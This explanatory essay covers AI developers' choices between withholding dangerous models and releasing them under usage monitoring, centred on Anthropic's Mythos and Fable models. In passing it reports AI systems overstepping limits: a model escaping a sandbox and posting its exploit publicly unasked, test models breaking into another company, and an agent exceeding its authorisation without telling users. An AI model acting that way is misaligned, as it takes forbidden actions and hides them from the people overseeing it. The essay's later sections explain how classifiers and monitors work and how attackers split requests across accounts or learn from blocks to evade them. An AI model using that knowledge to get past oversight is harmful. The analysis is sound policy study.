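# How AI developers choose between withholding dangerous models and monitoring their use

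## What developers can withhold and what they can monitor

A company that trains an AI model must decide who can use it and how much access to give them. For most models this is a commercial decision. It becomes a safety decision when the company judges the model dangerous, meaning able to help substantially with serious harm such as cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons. The company can then withhold the model, which means keeping it from general release even if a few partner organisations get it. Or it can release the model and use usage monitoring, in which software or staff check users' requests and the model's answers for misuse.

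In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, withheld Claude Mythos Preview, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company thought at the time that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Within nine weeks, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with automated blocking and compulsory record-keeping.

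A developer has more than the model to disclose or withhold, and whether it can monitor anything depends on where the model runs. The usual division into two settings, a model that stays behind the company's own service and a model that anyone can download, is therefore too coarse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) criticizes most debate about these decisions for assuming it.

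### The model, the technical details and the findings

Public disclosure can mean releasing the model itself, technical information about it, or findings made with it. A developer can release any one of these without the others.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale but published technical information about it. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is about 240 pages long and covers trials of the model's usefulness for biological weapons work, its scores on hacking tests, and reckless things that early versions did inside the company. It was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it was not putting on general sale.

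Anthropic leaves a good deal out of its 240-page document. It says little about training data beyond describing a "proprietary mix" of public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models. It also argues that a recent jump in its models' abilities came from human research, without significant help from AI. The company calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. Outside reviewers received more detail than the document contains.

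*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) separates technical details that help outsiders analyse a model's risks, such as test results, from those that help them rebuild it, such as training code and configuration settings. Solaiman considers the second kind more open to misuse, which gives developers a reason to withhold it while publishing the first. A system card contains mostly the first kind, so a company can publish one for a dangerous model without explaining how to rebuild it. The two kinds overlap slightly, because anyone rebuilding a model exactly would also need its training data, which Solaiman groups with the material for risk analysis.

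Developers can also publish a model's findings while withholding the model. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and it described several. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts three: a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security; a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg; and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system.

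Fable 5 was the reverse case. Anyone could use it, but *Behold Mythos!*, a review on the education site deeplearning.ai, noted that Anthropic did not disclose its size, architecture or training method. At the launch, Anthropic also described a week of largely autonomous genomics research by Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, but did not publish the results, which it promised for the coming months. So news that a developer has "released" or "withheld" something is of little use unless readers know whether it was the model, the technical details or the research findings.

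### How usage monitoring works

A user of a hosted model sends a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or a whole file of code, to a data centre. The model runs there and returns an answer. Businesses usually send prompts through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software call the model directly. In both cases, the request arrives under an account registered to a person or organisation. The account lets the developer link a user's requests to one another or block the user.

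A log is the stored record of these exchanges. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, creates "abuse monitoring logs" for all use of its API by default and ordinarily keeps them for up to 30 days. These logs may contain the prompts and responses, along with data derived from them.

Some of that derived data comes from classifiers. A classifier is a separate automated system, usually a smaller AI model, that judges whether a request or an answer falls in a prohibited or risky category. It can wrongly flag a harmless request (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). The developer can reduce one kind of error by moving the boundary between what is flagged and what is allowed, but this increases the other. Anthropic moved the boundary a long way toward blocking for Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are probably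 harmless but blocks anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

Developers also choose how the system handles a flagged request. It can refuse to answer or use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic routed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and told users whenever this happened. It did the same with apparent attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. By August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), flagged biology requests were going to Opus 5 instead.

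Products often combine monitoring with blocking, but a developer can also flag activity and take no further action at the time. Anthropic did this with the vetted partners who got Mythos Preview. It used classifiers to look for three grades of activity: work with almost no innocent use, such as developing computer worms; work with some innocent uses but a large potential for damage, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw); and everyday security work, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic didn't block any of the three, because partners were supposed to be doing much of this work.

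Logs are useful even after a classifier has checked each exchange, because some misuse looks innocent one request at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that its systems can detect only by analyzing many requests together. ("Covered Model" is the company's label for models whose prompts and answers it keeps for at least 30 days by default.) OpenAI acknowledges the same limit in its checks on customers with zero data retention, a contractual promise that the company does not keep prompts and answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing safety systems evaluate each of these customers' interactions individually.

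### Why the model has to stay put

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Prompts go to whichever computer is running the file. If that computer belongs to the developer, the developer can see them. If it belongs to a partner, the developer and the partner can arrange the monitoring between them. For example, Amazon and Google both offer Claude models through their own clouds, and Anthropic lets the retained records for Covered Models stay there. If the computer belongs to the user, the developer doesn't receive the prompts and can't classify or log them.

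Publishing a model's parameters so that anyone can run and change it on their own machines (open weights) therefore ends monitoring for every downloaded copy. Toh and Jain list other controls that a host has over its own service but not over a copy on somebody else's hardware: limiting how fast someone uses the model, investigating abuse, cutting off an account, improving the safeguards and retiring the model. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its safety features, since they are part of the file.

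The cost of hardware somewhat limits who can run a published model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a model is available and whether people can use it in practice. It estimates that running Meta's openly published Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost $200,000 or more, not including the servers. Few hobbyists will pay that. But renting the machines is often easier, and a criminal group or a government could afford to rent or buy, so the expense mostly excludes the less worrying users.

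By contrast, a developer can end access to a hosted model within hours. On 12 June 2026, three days after launch, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users in response to a US government export order, and it restored access on 1 July. Nobody could have recalled a model that users had already downloaded. But a developer keeps this control only as long as the weights don't leak. In 2022 Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion, intending to publish the weights later. Solaiman records that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

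### From GPT-2 to the release gradient

OpenAI faced a version of this choice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a far weaker model that wrote coherent paragraphs. It announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and released a technical paper and a much smaller model. It withheld the full model's weights for fear that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, and it also withheld the training dataset and training code. The company called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work.

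In May OpenAI settled on what it called staged release, publishing a family of models gradually from smallest to largest. It had released a model with 124 million parameters in February, and followed it with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, OpenAI studied the risks and shared the larger versions with outside researchers, including groups at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface for drawing samples.

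By November the company had found minimal evidence of misuse. The published versions ran on other people's computers, so the company had no logs of their use and relied largely on watching public websites and anonymous forums. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report some talk of misuse there, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and a small number of explicit plans. They concede that state-backed groups and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe, so the finding is reassuring about amateurs but provides little evidence about anyone else.

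Meanwhile, students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University had each replicated GPT-2, and the Brown group published its version, partly to prove that it could. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer stop anyone who was motivated. Chip Huyen, an engineer quoted in The Decoder, thought at the time that the staged release had done little good because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. For several years it mostly did not, as developers tested their models, added safeguards and then released them, until Anthropic held back Mythos Preview.

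Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, developed a theory of the hosted alternative and named it "structured access." Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that a developer can let people use a model without giving them a file they can copy. This requires controls on who may do what with the model, and further controls that stop users from modifying or reproducing it to escape the first set. Shevlane's early example is GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered only through its own service. The company approved some uses, banned others such as spam, judged the rest case by case, and could block customers who broke the rules.

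The argument against relying on selective disclosure is that good and bad uses usually require the same know-how. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive output, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model for anything, and the rest could not use it at all. Recipients can also pass on what a developer discloses, and the developer cannot take it back. For these reasons, Shevlane does not count the release of GPT-2 as structured access. OpenAI gave out the model files themselves, starting with smaller, weaker versions, which were worse at harmless writing as well as at fake news.

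A year later Solaiman arranged the options on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or app, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. The more open a system is, the more thoroughly outsiders can study it and the less control its developer has over what they do with it. Developers can still track API users for risky behaviour, but downloads are hard to track. Staged release differs from the other levels because it is a timetable, and Solaiman notes that GPT-2 might by then have counted as downloadable.

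Developers can also limit access to selected people at several of these levels, although users may share their passwords or, with a downloadable model, send the file to a friend. Programmes that give vetted users a model others do not get, or fewer restrictions on a model, are called trusted access. Anthropic's June launch included both general and restricted access. The company describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, the first for general use and the second for a small number of trusted partners.

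A developer has four broad options for a dangerous model and can use more than one at once.

| Position | Who gets the model | What the developer sees | Can the developer revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Its own staff, sometimes a few partners | Internal use, and partners' use where it monitors them | Yes |
| Release under monitoring | Anyone who opens an account | Prompts, answers and classifier flags, for as long as it keeps logs | Yes, for one account or for everyone |
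| Admit verified users | People and organisations that pass a check | The same, plus who the user is and often why they want the model | Yes, though users may have shared their logins |
| Release openly | Anyone with the hardware to run it | Nothing from copies on other people's machines | No |

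## The case for withholding the model

The main argument for withholding a dangerous model from general release is that defenders should have it first. AI can now find flaws in software faster than people can repair them. If everyone gets such a model on the same day, attackers can start exploiting the flaws at once, while defenders need weeks or months to fix them.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview. In the launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it expected similar abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people less committed to using them safely. It wanted the maintainers of important software to prepare before then. A blog post that leaked before the launch, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, warned of models that can exploit vulnerabilities "in ways that far outpace the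 efforts of defenders."

Anthropic's stated goal was to let users have such models at scale once it had better safeguards. The case for withholding them therefore depends on how long the defenders' lead lasts and what they manage to do with it.

### When disclosure helps defenders

Two years before Toby Shevlane described structured access, he and Allan Dafoe developed a theory about whether publishing research that people could misuse helps attackers or defenders more (*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, 2020).

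Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the same thing themselves or got it from other attackers, or to those who can't understand or apply it. It most helps attackers whose ability falls in between, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." The range depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight mostly helps capable groups that had narrowly missed it, while finished code helps weaker ones. With some software flaws, almost anyone can carry out the attack once somebody else has written the exploit.

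How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many people will work on a solution, whether a solution exists and how much it costs to spread. Publishing a software flaw helps them a lot, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Flaws in locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master-key systems, building by building. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

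Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing software flaws often helps defenders, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. They warn AI researchers against assuming the same about their own work. Much AI misuse exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively expect publication to make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the economic and scientific benefits of openness, so a disclosure that is bad for security could still be worthwhile overall.

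Openness has its best record in software, where the danger from Mythos Preview lay, but that record depends on patches keeping up with discoveries. A model that finds thousands of flaws at once can overwhelm the people who write the patches. The model also widens the Goldilocks zone, since it can write exploits for people who couldn't write their own. Anthropic treated the model much as security researchers treat a flaw, which they report to the vendor first and to the public later, conventionally after 90 days.

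### The decision on Mythos Preview

Anthropic first decided when its own staff could use Mythos Preview. With earlier models, employees could use a new version as soon as the results of tests run during training looked good enough. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic kept the first usable version away from its internal coding agents for 24 hours. During that time, a team ran about a dozen sets of tests to check the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. They replayed a week of real coding requests, checked whether the model was hiding its abilities, and pressed it to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended allowing internal use, which began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

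The review missed the worst behaviour, which emerged only in later monitored use. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from an isolated computer and notify a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its exploit on obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic says the review missed such behaviour because its tests couldn't imitate very long working sessions and the worst actions were too rare to show up in a day. The review was also meant to protect Anthropic's own systems from the model, so it revealed little about what strangers might do with it.

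In Anthropic's hacking tests, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges used from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, in every one of ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, it scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a third test, the models were given crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and had to produce working exploits. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one of the underlying bugs, and did so unreliably, while Mythos Preview exploited four. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so it was easier than attacking a real Firefox user. More worryingly, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

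Outside testers had the model attack a simulated corporate network, a job they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, and it was the first leading model to finish. But the network had no active defenders and little monitoring. The model also failed on a simulation of industrial control systems and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The tests are therefore much stronger evidence of a danger to small, badly defended networks than to well-defended ones, though the testers expected the model to do better with a larger computing budget.

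Anthropic notes in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. The system card's assessment under that policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concludes that catastrophic risks remained low. The card covers hacking in a separate chapter. Anthropic therefore withheld the model by choice and could lift the restriction whenever it wanted. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it still considered existing safeguards too weak for a general release. It released Fable 5 one week later.

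### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders the model through Project Glasswing. The programme started with eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Its terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic expected partners to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, and stage mock attacks on their own systems. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

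On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on that member alone could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so even the enlarged programme included well under 1% of them. In October Anthropic moved the members into one tier of a broader scheme for verified security professionals.

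Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself and reported 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Businesses, by contrast, had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses being able to fix their own code without waiting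 for a volunteer. Even so, the number of repairs made with a public model complicates the case for withholding.

Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard of the open-source flaws it has reported, whatever their severity. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, gives the totals for 22 May as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. Between those dates, it reported about 650 flaws a month and learned of roughly 100 patches a month, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

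These figures are rough because they include the work of other Claude models, some of the reports are unchecked and may be wrong, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the November totals leave out duplicates that earlier totals included, so the true rate of new reports was somewhat higher than the totals show. A patch also protects only the users who install it.

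### How much a head start is worth

A hypothetical example shows how repair speed and the length of the defenders' lead interact. Suppose a new model reveals 1,000 serious flaws on its first day. Only defenders have the model, and they repair 100 flaws a month. After six months, a rival releases an equally good model without safeguards, and attackers start using it. The remaining 400 flaws take another four months to repair, with an average of 200 open at a time. That makes 800 flaw-months of exposure, where one flaw-month is one flaw left open for one month while attackers have the tool.

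Without a head start, attackers would have had the model for all ten months of repairs, with an average of 500 flaws open, or 5,000 flaw-months of exposure. A six-month lead lets defenders repair 60% of the flaws before attackers get the model, but it removes 84% of the exposure because the remaining flaws are also open to attack for less time.

| Repairs a month | Month in which rivals match the model | Flaws still open then | Exposure with the head start (flaw-months) | Exposure without it (flaw-months) |
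|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 6 | 400 | 800 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 900 | 4,050 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 6 | 880 | 19,360 | 25,000 |

If there are N flaws, defenders repair r of them a month and the lead over a rival lasts T months, the fraction of exposure that remains is (1 − rT/N)², or zero once rT reaches N. Halving the lead has the same effect as halving the repair rate, because the formula depends only on their product for a given N. A lead also reduces exposure less if the rival's model finds different flaws from those defenders have fixed.

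Withholding can do harm if attackers already have an equally good model, because it then only keeps the tool from people who would use it to fix flaws. Suppose attackers have such a model on the first day, and a general release would bring in enough extra defenders to triple repairs from 100 to 300 a month. Exposure would be about 1,700 flaw-months with the release and 5,000 without it.

Real companies that can repair their own code quickly, as Mozilla did, resemble the top of the table, while the open-source projects are closer to the bottom. At 100 patches a month, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws. Maintainers may be fixing the most dangerous flaws first, which would make the lead more useful than it appears from these totals. Still, a few months of exclusive access can't help a project much if nobody is free to write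 patches.

### Rivals, leaks and marketing

Critics of withholding can point out that rivals catch up, and Anthropic agrees. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. There were already signs of competition. The security company VulnCheck found several flaws in Anthropic's records that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic reported them. Another firm, AISLE, had found and supplied a fix for one flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that over the summer, two OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. These events make a lead of several years very hard to believe, though they don't show when a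 rival matched Mythos Preview.

Shevlane and Dafoe offer two replies. First, developers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. A government may have the staff to build its own tools, but many criminals don't, so withholding still delays them. Second, "someone else will publish it soon" should not count as a reason to publish, because every developer could say it. Developers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The first reply seems much stronger here, because if a rival is going to release an unguarded model in month six, defenders have only six months to prepare, whatever the whole field ought to do.

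Access can also leak. Two weeks after the April announcement, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. The group included a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors. According to Fortune (2026), the group had used the model continuously since the release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out. David Lindner, a security executive, told the magazine he was not surprised that access had leaked so quickly. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no breach beyond the contractor's environment.

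A few unauthorised users are far less dangerous than a general release, and Anthropic could still cut them off because the weights had not leaked. But Anthropic's restrictions had failed to keep this group out, and the group seems to have chosen to do no harm. A programme with 200 member organisations also has more employees and contractors to worry about than one with 50.

Other critics suspect that "too dangerous to release" is advertising. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* criticises "marketing hype" in Anthropic's account and notes that older models can find many of the same bugs, though more slowly and possibly less well. An early count by VulnCheck gave sceptics some support. It found 40 CVEs (numbered public records of software flaws) that credited Anthropic's researchers, but only one that explicitly credited Glasswing.

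Some of that gap was due to timing, because finders normally give the vendor 90 days before disclosing a flaw. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 230 CVEs, and outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed. Anthropic engaged those firms, but it did not control Mozilla or the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, a code computed from the report's contents, so that anyone can later check that the disclosed details match the original report.

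The model's abilities were real, but that doesn't settle whether Anthropic needed to withhold it, and a company can profit from a warning even when it is true. Independent developer Willison (2026) sides with Anthropic in the blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. But evidence of the model's skill can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released it in April with strong blocking.

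### A bigger jump later

People who worry about AI taking over make a different criticism. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written four months into Mythos's internal use, argues that withholding a model from the public does nothing about its most dangerous use, which is inside the company that built it. A company can use an AI to develop its successor, and that successor to develop another. If the AI doing this work has bad goals, or serves only a few people, the later models may inherit the problem long before the public sees them. Meanwhile, the public gets used to weaker systems and is less prepared when a much stronger one arrives. The essay recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and its own use.

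Anthropic's system card gives some support to this worry. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as without AI, at a time when hardly anyone outside the company could use it. The company cautions that this amounts to much less than a fourfold speed-up in research, and estimates that overall progress sped up less than twofold. But even a modest speed-up widens the gap if the public has to wait for access.

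The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, and it names faster AI research by other developers as perhaps the biggest drawback of public release. It still argues that Mythos should have been released soon after training, on the grounds that the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. Anthropic was worried about a smaller and more immediate threat, a wave of cyberattacks on software not yet patched. A delay of weeks or months makes sense for that purpose. Routine delays are much harder to defend, because each one would widen the gap between the company's internal and public models unless it also slowed its internal work.

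Developers can also reduce the jump by widening access in steps. Anthropic partly did this when it expanded Glasswing, and it planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. According to the essay, limited access is probably not enough, because only a full release shows the general public what AI can do.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason in September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's standard for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. It was less inclined than earlier models to give up when a task got difficult, but it sometimes carried on without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* adds that it occasionally used outside tools and services when that could be risky.

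The head-start argument does not apply to Astra, because nobody gains by getting an unreliable agent before everyone else. Checking users' identities wouldn't help much either, since the model could exceed its instructions while working for an honest customer, so the remedy is to change the model. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, according to Siasat's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model*. It treated Astra as a separate matter, and hopes to reuse Astra's base model in later versions of GPT-6.

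## The case for general release under monitoring

Supporters of general release accept that a developer has to stop some uses of a dangerous model, but they object to withholding all the others too. Most people want a model for harmless programming, office work or research. If the developer can recognise the few dangerous requests, it can block them, monitor for any it misses, and let everyone else benefit from the model.

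Claude Fable 5 is the best test of this argument, because it has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day. At the launch, Anthropic reported that Stripe, a payments company, had used Fable 5 to overhaul a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The work had nothing to do with hacking or viruses. Anthropic also charged less than half as much for Fable 5 as it had for Mythos Preview.

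In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends releasing Fable with safeguards by comparing it with the realistic alternative. Anthropic was not going to sell Mythos to everyone, so users would otherwise have had the older Opus 4.8. A user whom the safeguards send back to Opus in 5% of sessions is still better off than one who has only Opus.

That seems right for honest users. An attacker whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 also gains nothing new, since Opus was already on sale. But this holds only while the safeguards work. Fable 5 is no weaker than Mythos 5, so anyone who gets past its safeguards can use the abilities that Anthropic was restricting.

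General release also helped defenders less than one might expect. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and Anthropic's system card concludes that Fable 5 helps no more with hacking tasks than Opus 4.8. In June, the hundreds of thousands of organisations outside Project Glasswing got a model that was much better at coding but no better at finding flaws.

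### One request, from prompt to enforcement

To test the company's defences, an employee of a small company might give Fable 5 some of its code and ask the model to find the security flaws and write a working exploit for each. A thief who had stolen the code might ask for the same thing.

The first check is a probe, a small detector that screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the exchange to a classifier, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the request. This saves money because the more expensive classifier runs only on exchanges the probe flags. In tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a similar design added less than a fortieth as much computing overhead as a classifier that evaluated each exchange in full.

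The checks cover everything the model reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, this includes files, search results and material remembered from earlier conversations, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's question is innocent.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains the classifier to sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifier to do |
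|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Mock attacks on a network, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from some mistaken blocks |

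The employee's request spans two categories. Looking for ordinary flaws is low-risk, but writing exploits is high-risk, so the classifier should block it. Anthropic acknowledges that professionals do such work every day, and that whether it is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. The text of a request often doesn't show either.

What happens after a block depends on the product. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the fallback model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. A business using the API gets a refusal with a reason, unless it has set up a fallback. Opus has separate safeguards and may also refuse the exploit, in which case the company can apply to Anthropic's verification scheme for security work.

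Monitoring would have continued even if the classifier had allowed the request. In both cases, Anthropic stores the prompt and the answer, normally for 30 days, and automated systems search them for signs of misuse. Anthropic staff can't read these records by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can get access if something is flagged. Each time a reviewer looks, the access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter.

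The last step is enforcement against the account. Anthropic applies enforcement to all traffic on these models, although its published rules for them don't specify the penalties. Users can report a mistaken flag, and API customers can appeal. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. Bans stop careless amateurs, but thezvi considers them almost useless against foreign adversaries, who can presumably open new accounts.

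### The four areas covered at launch

Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of leading AI models. At launch, the safeguards affected under 5% of sessions on average, but their effect varied widely between users. A programmer might hardly notice them, while a biologist could find that most questions went to Opus.

Anthropic made the biology safeguards so broad partly because of its own tests. In one exercise, six teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease, using Mythos 5. Each team paired a biologist who had a doctorate with an AI specialist. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Six teams are too few to measure the effect precisely, and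 the task was defensive, but the result suggests that the model can substitute for some scarce expertise.

Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Blocking only a narrow list of weapons questions no longer seemed safe enough, so for the time being the company sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus.

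The safeguard on AI development caused the most trouble. Anthropic worried that rivals would use Fable 5 to build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. At first, it planned to make the model less effective for such work without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users were furious, and within 48 hours Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback.

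Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the safeguard. A visible block shows people where the boundary is, which helps them work around it, so a visible safeguard has to cover more ground and stop more harmless requests. But thezvi argues that secret interference is worse, because far more than 0.03% of users would start to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. Such suspicion is a serious problem for a system that depends on users accepting the developer's monitoring.

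### Why judging each request alone is not enough

Anthropic thinks its classifiers can be beaten, but it expects Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It wants any remaining way around them to take enough time and resources that Anthropic can notice it before anyone uses it at scale. On this plan, blocking gives Anthropic time to detect an attack through monitoring, so the delay achieves little if nobody is looking for one.

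Some misuse also becomes visible only over a series of requests. In one set of hacking tests, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. The model itself can sometimes recognize such misuse within a single conversation. In a simulated influence campaign, Mythos 5 declined later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced. But neither the model nor a classifier that sees one exchange can connect a request to an earlier conversation under another account.

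A classifier that checks each request separately can miss most harmful requests and still flag most campaigns of misuse. Suppose a campaign needs 20 related requests, each with an independent 10% chance of raising a flag. The probability that at least one raises a flag is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The chances often aren't independent, however. The same person writes the requests for the same purpose and in much the same way, so whatever makes the classifier miss the first one may make it miss the rest. An attacker who gets blocked can learn from it and change the next request. In the table, the average chance per request is 10% in every row, but the chance varies more between campaigns in the lower rows.

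| How flags are distributed | Chance of at least one flag in 20 requests |
|---|---|
| Every request in every campaign has an independent 10% chance | 88% |
| Requests have a 19% chance in half of campaigns and a 1% chance in the other half | 58% |
| The classifier flags every request in one campaign out of ten, and none in the others | 10% |

Variation in how easy campaigns are to flag lowers the developer's overall chance of noticing one, because the extra flags mostly go to campaigns it would have noticed anyway. If the most skilled attackers are also the hardest to flag, the campaigns it misses will tend to be the most harmful.

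A single flag is also weak evidence of misuse. If each harmless request has an independent 1% chance of a false positive, an innocent user who sends 20 of them has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once, but a less than 2% chance of being flagged twice or more. An attacker whose requests each have an independent 10% chance of being flagged, as in the first row, would still reach two flags 61% of the time. Waiting for a second flag only works if the developer can tell which requests come from the same person, because someone who sends one request from each of 20 accounts will never get two flags on any account.

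Stored records let the developer compare requests across accounts and combine signals that are each too weak to raise a flag. If the developer learns of a new kind of attack, it can search recent traffic for accounts that have already used it. It can also study false positives and correct them. Most of this would be impossible with only a count of flags, because the count excludes misuse that was never flagged.

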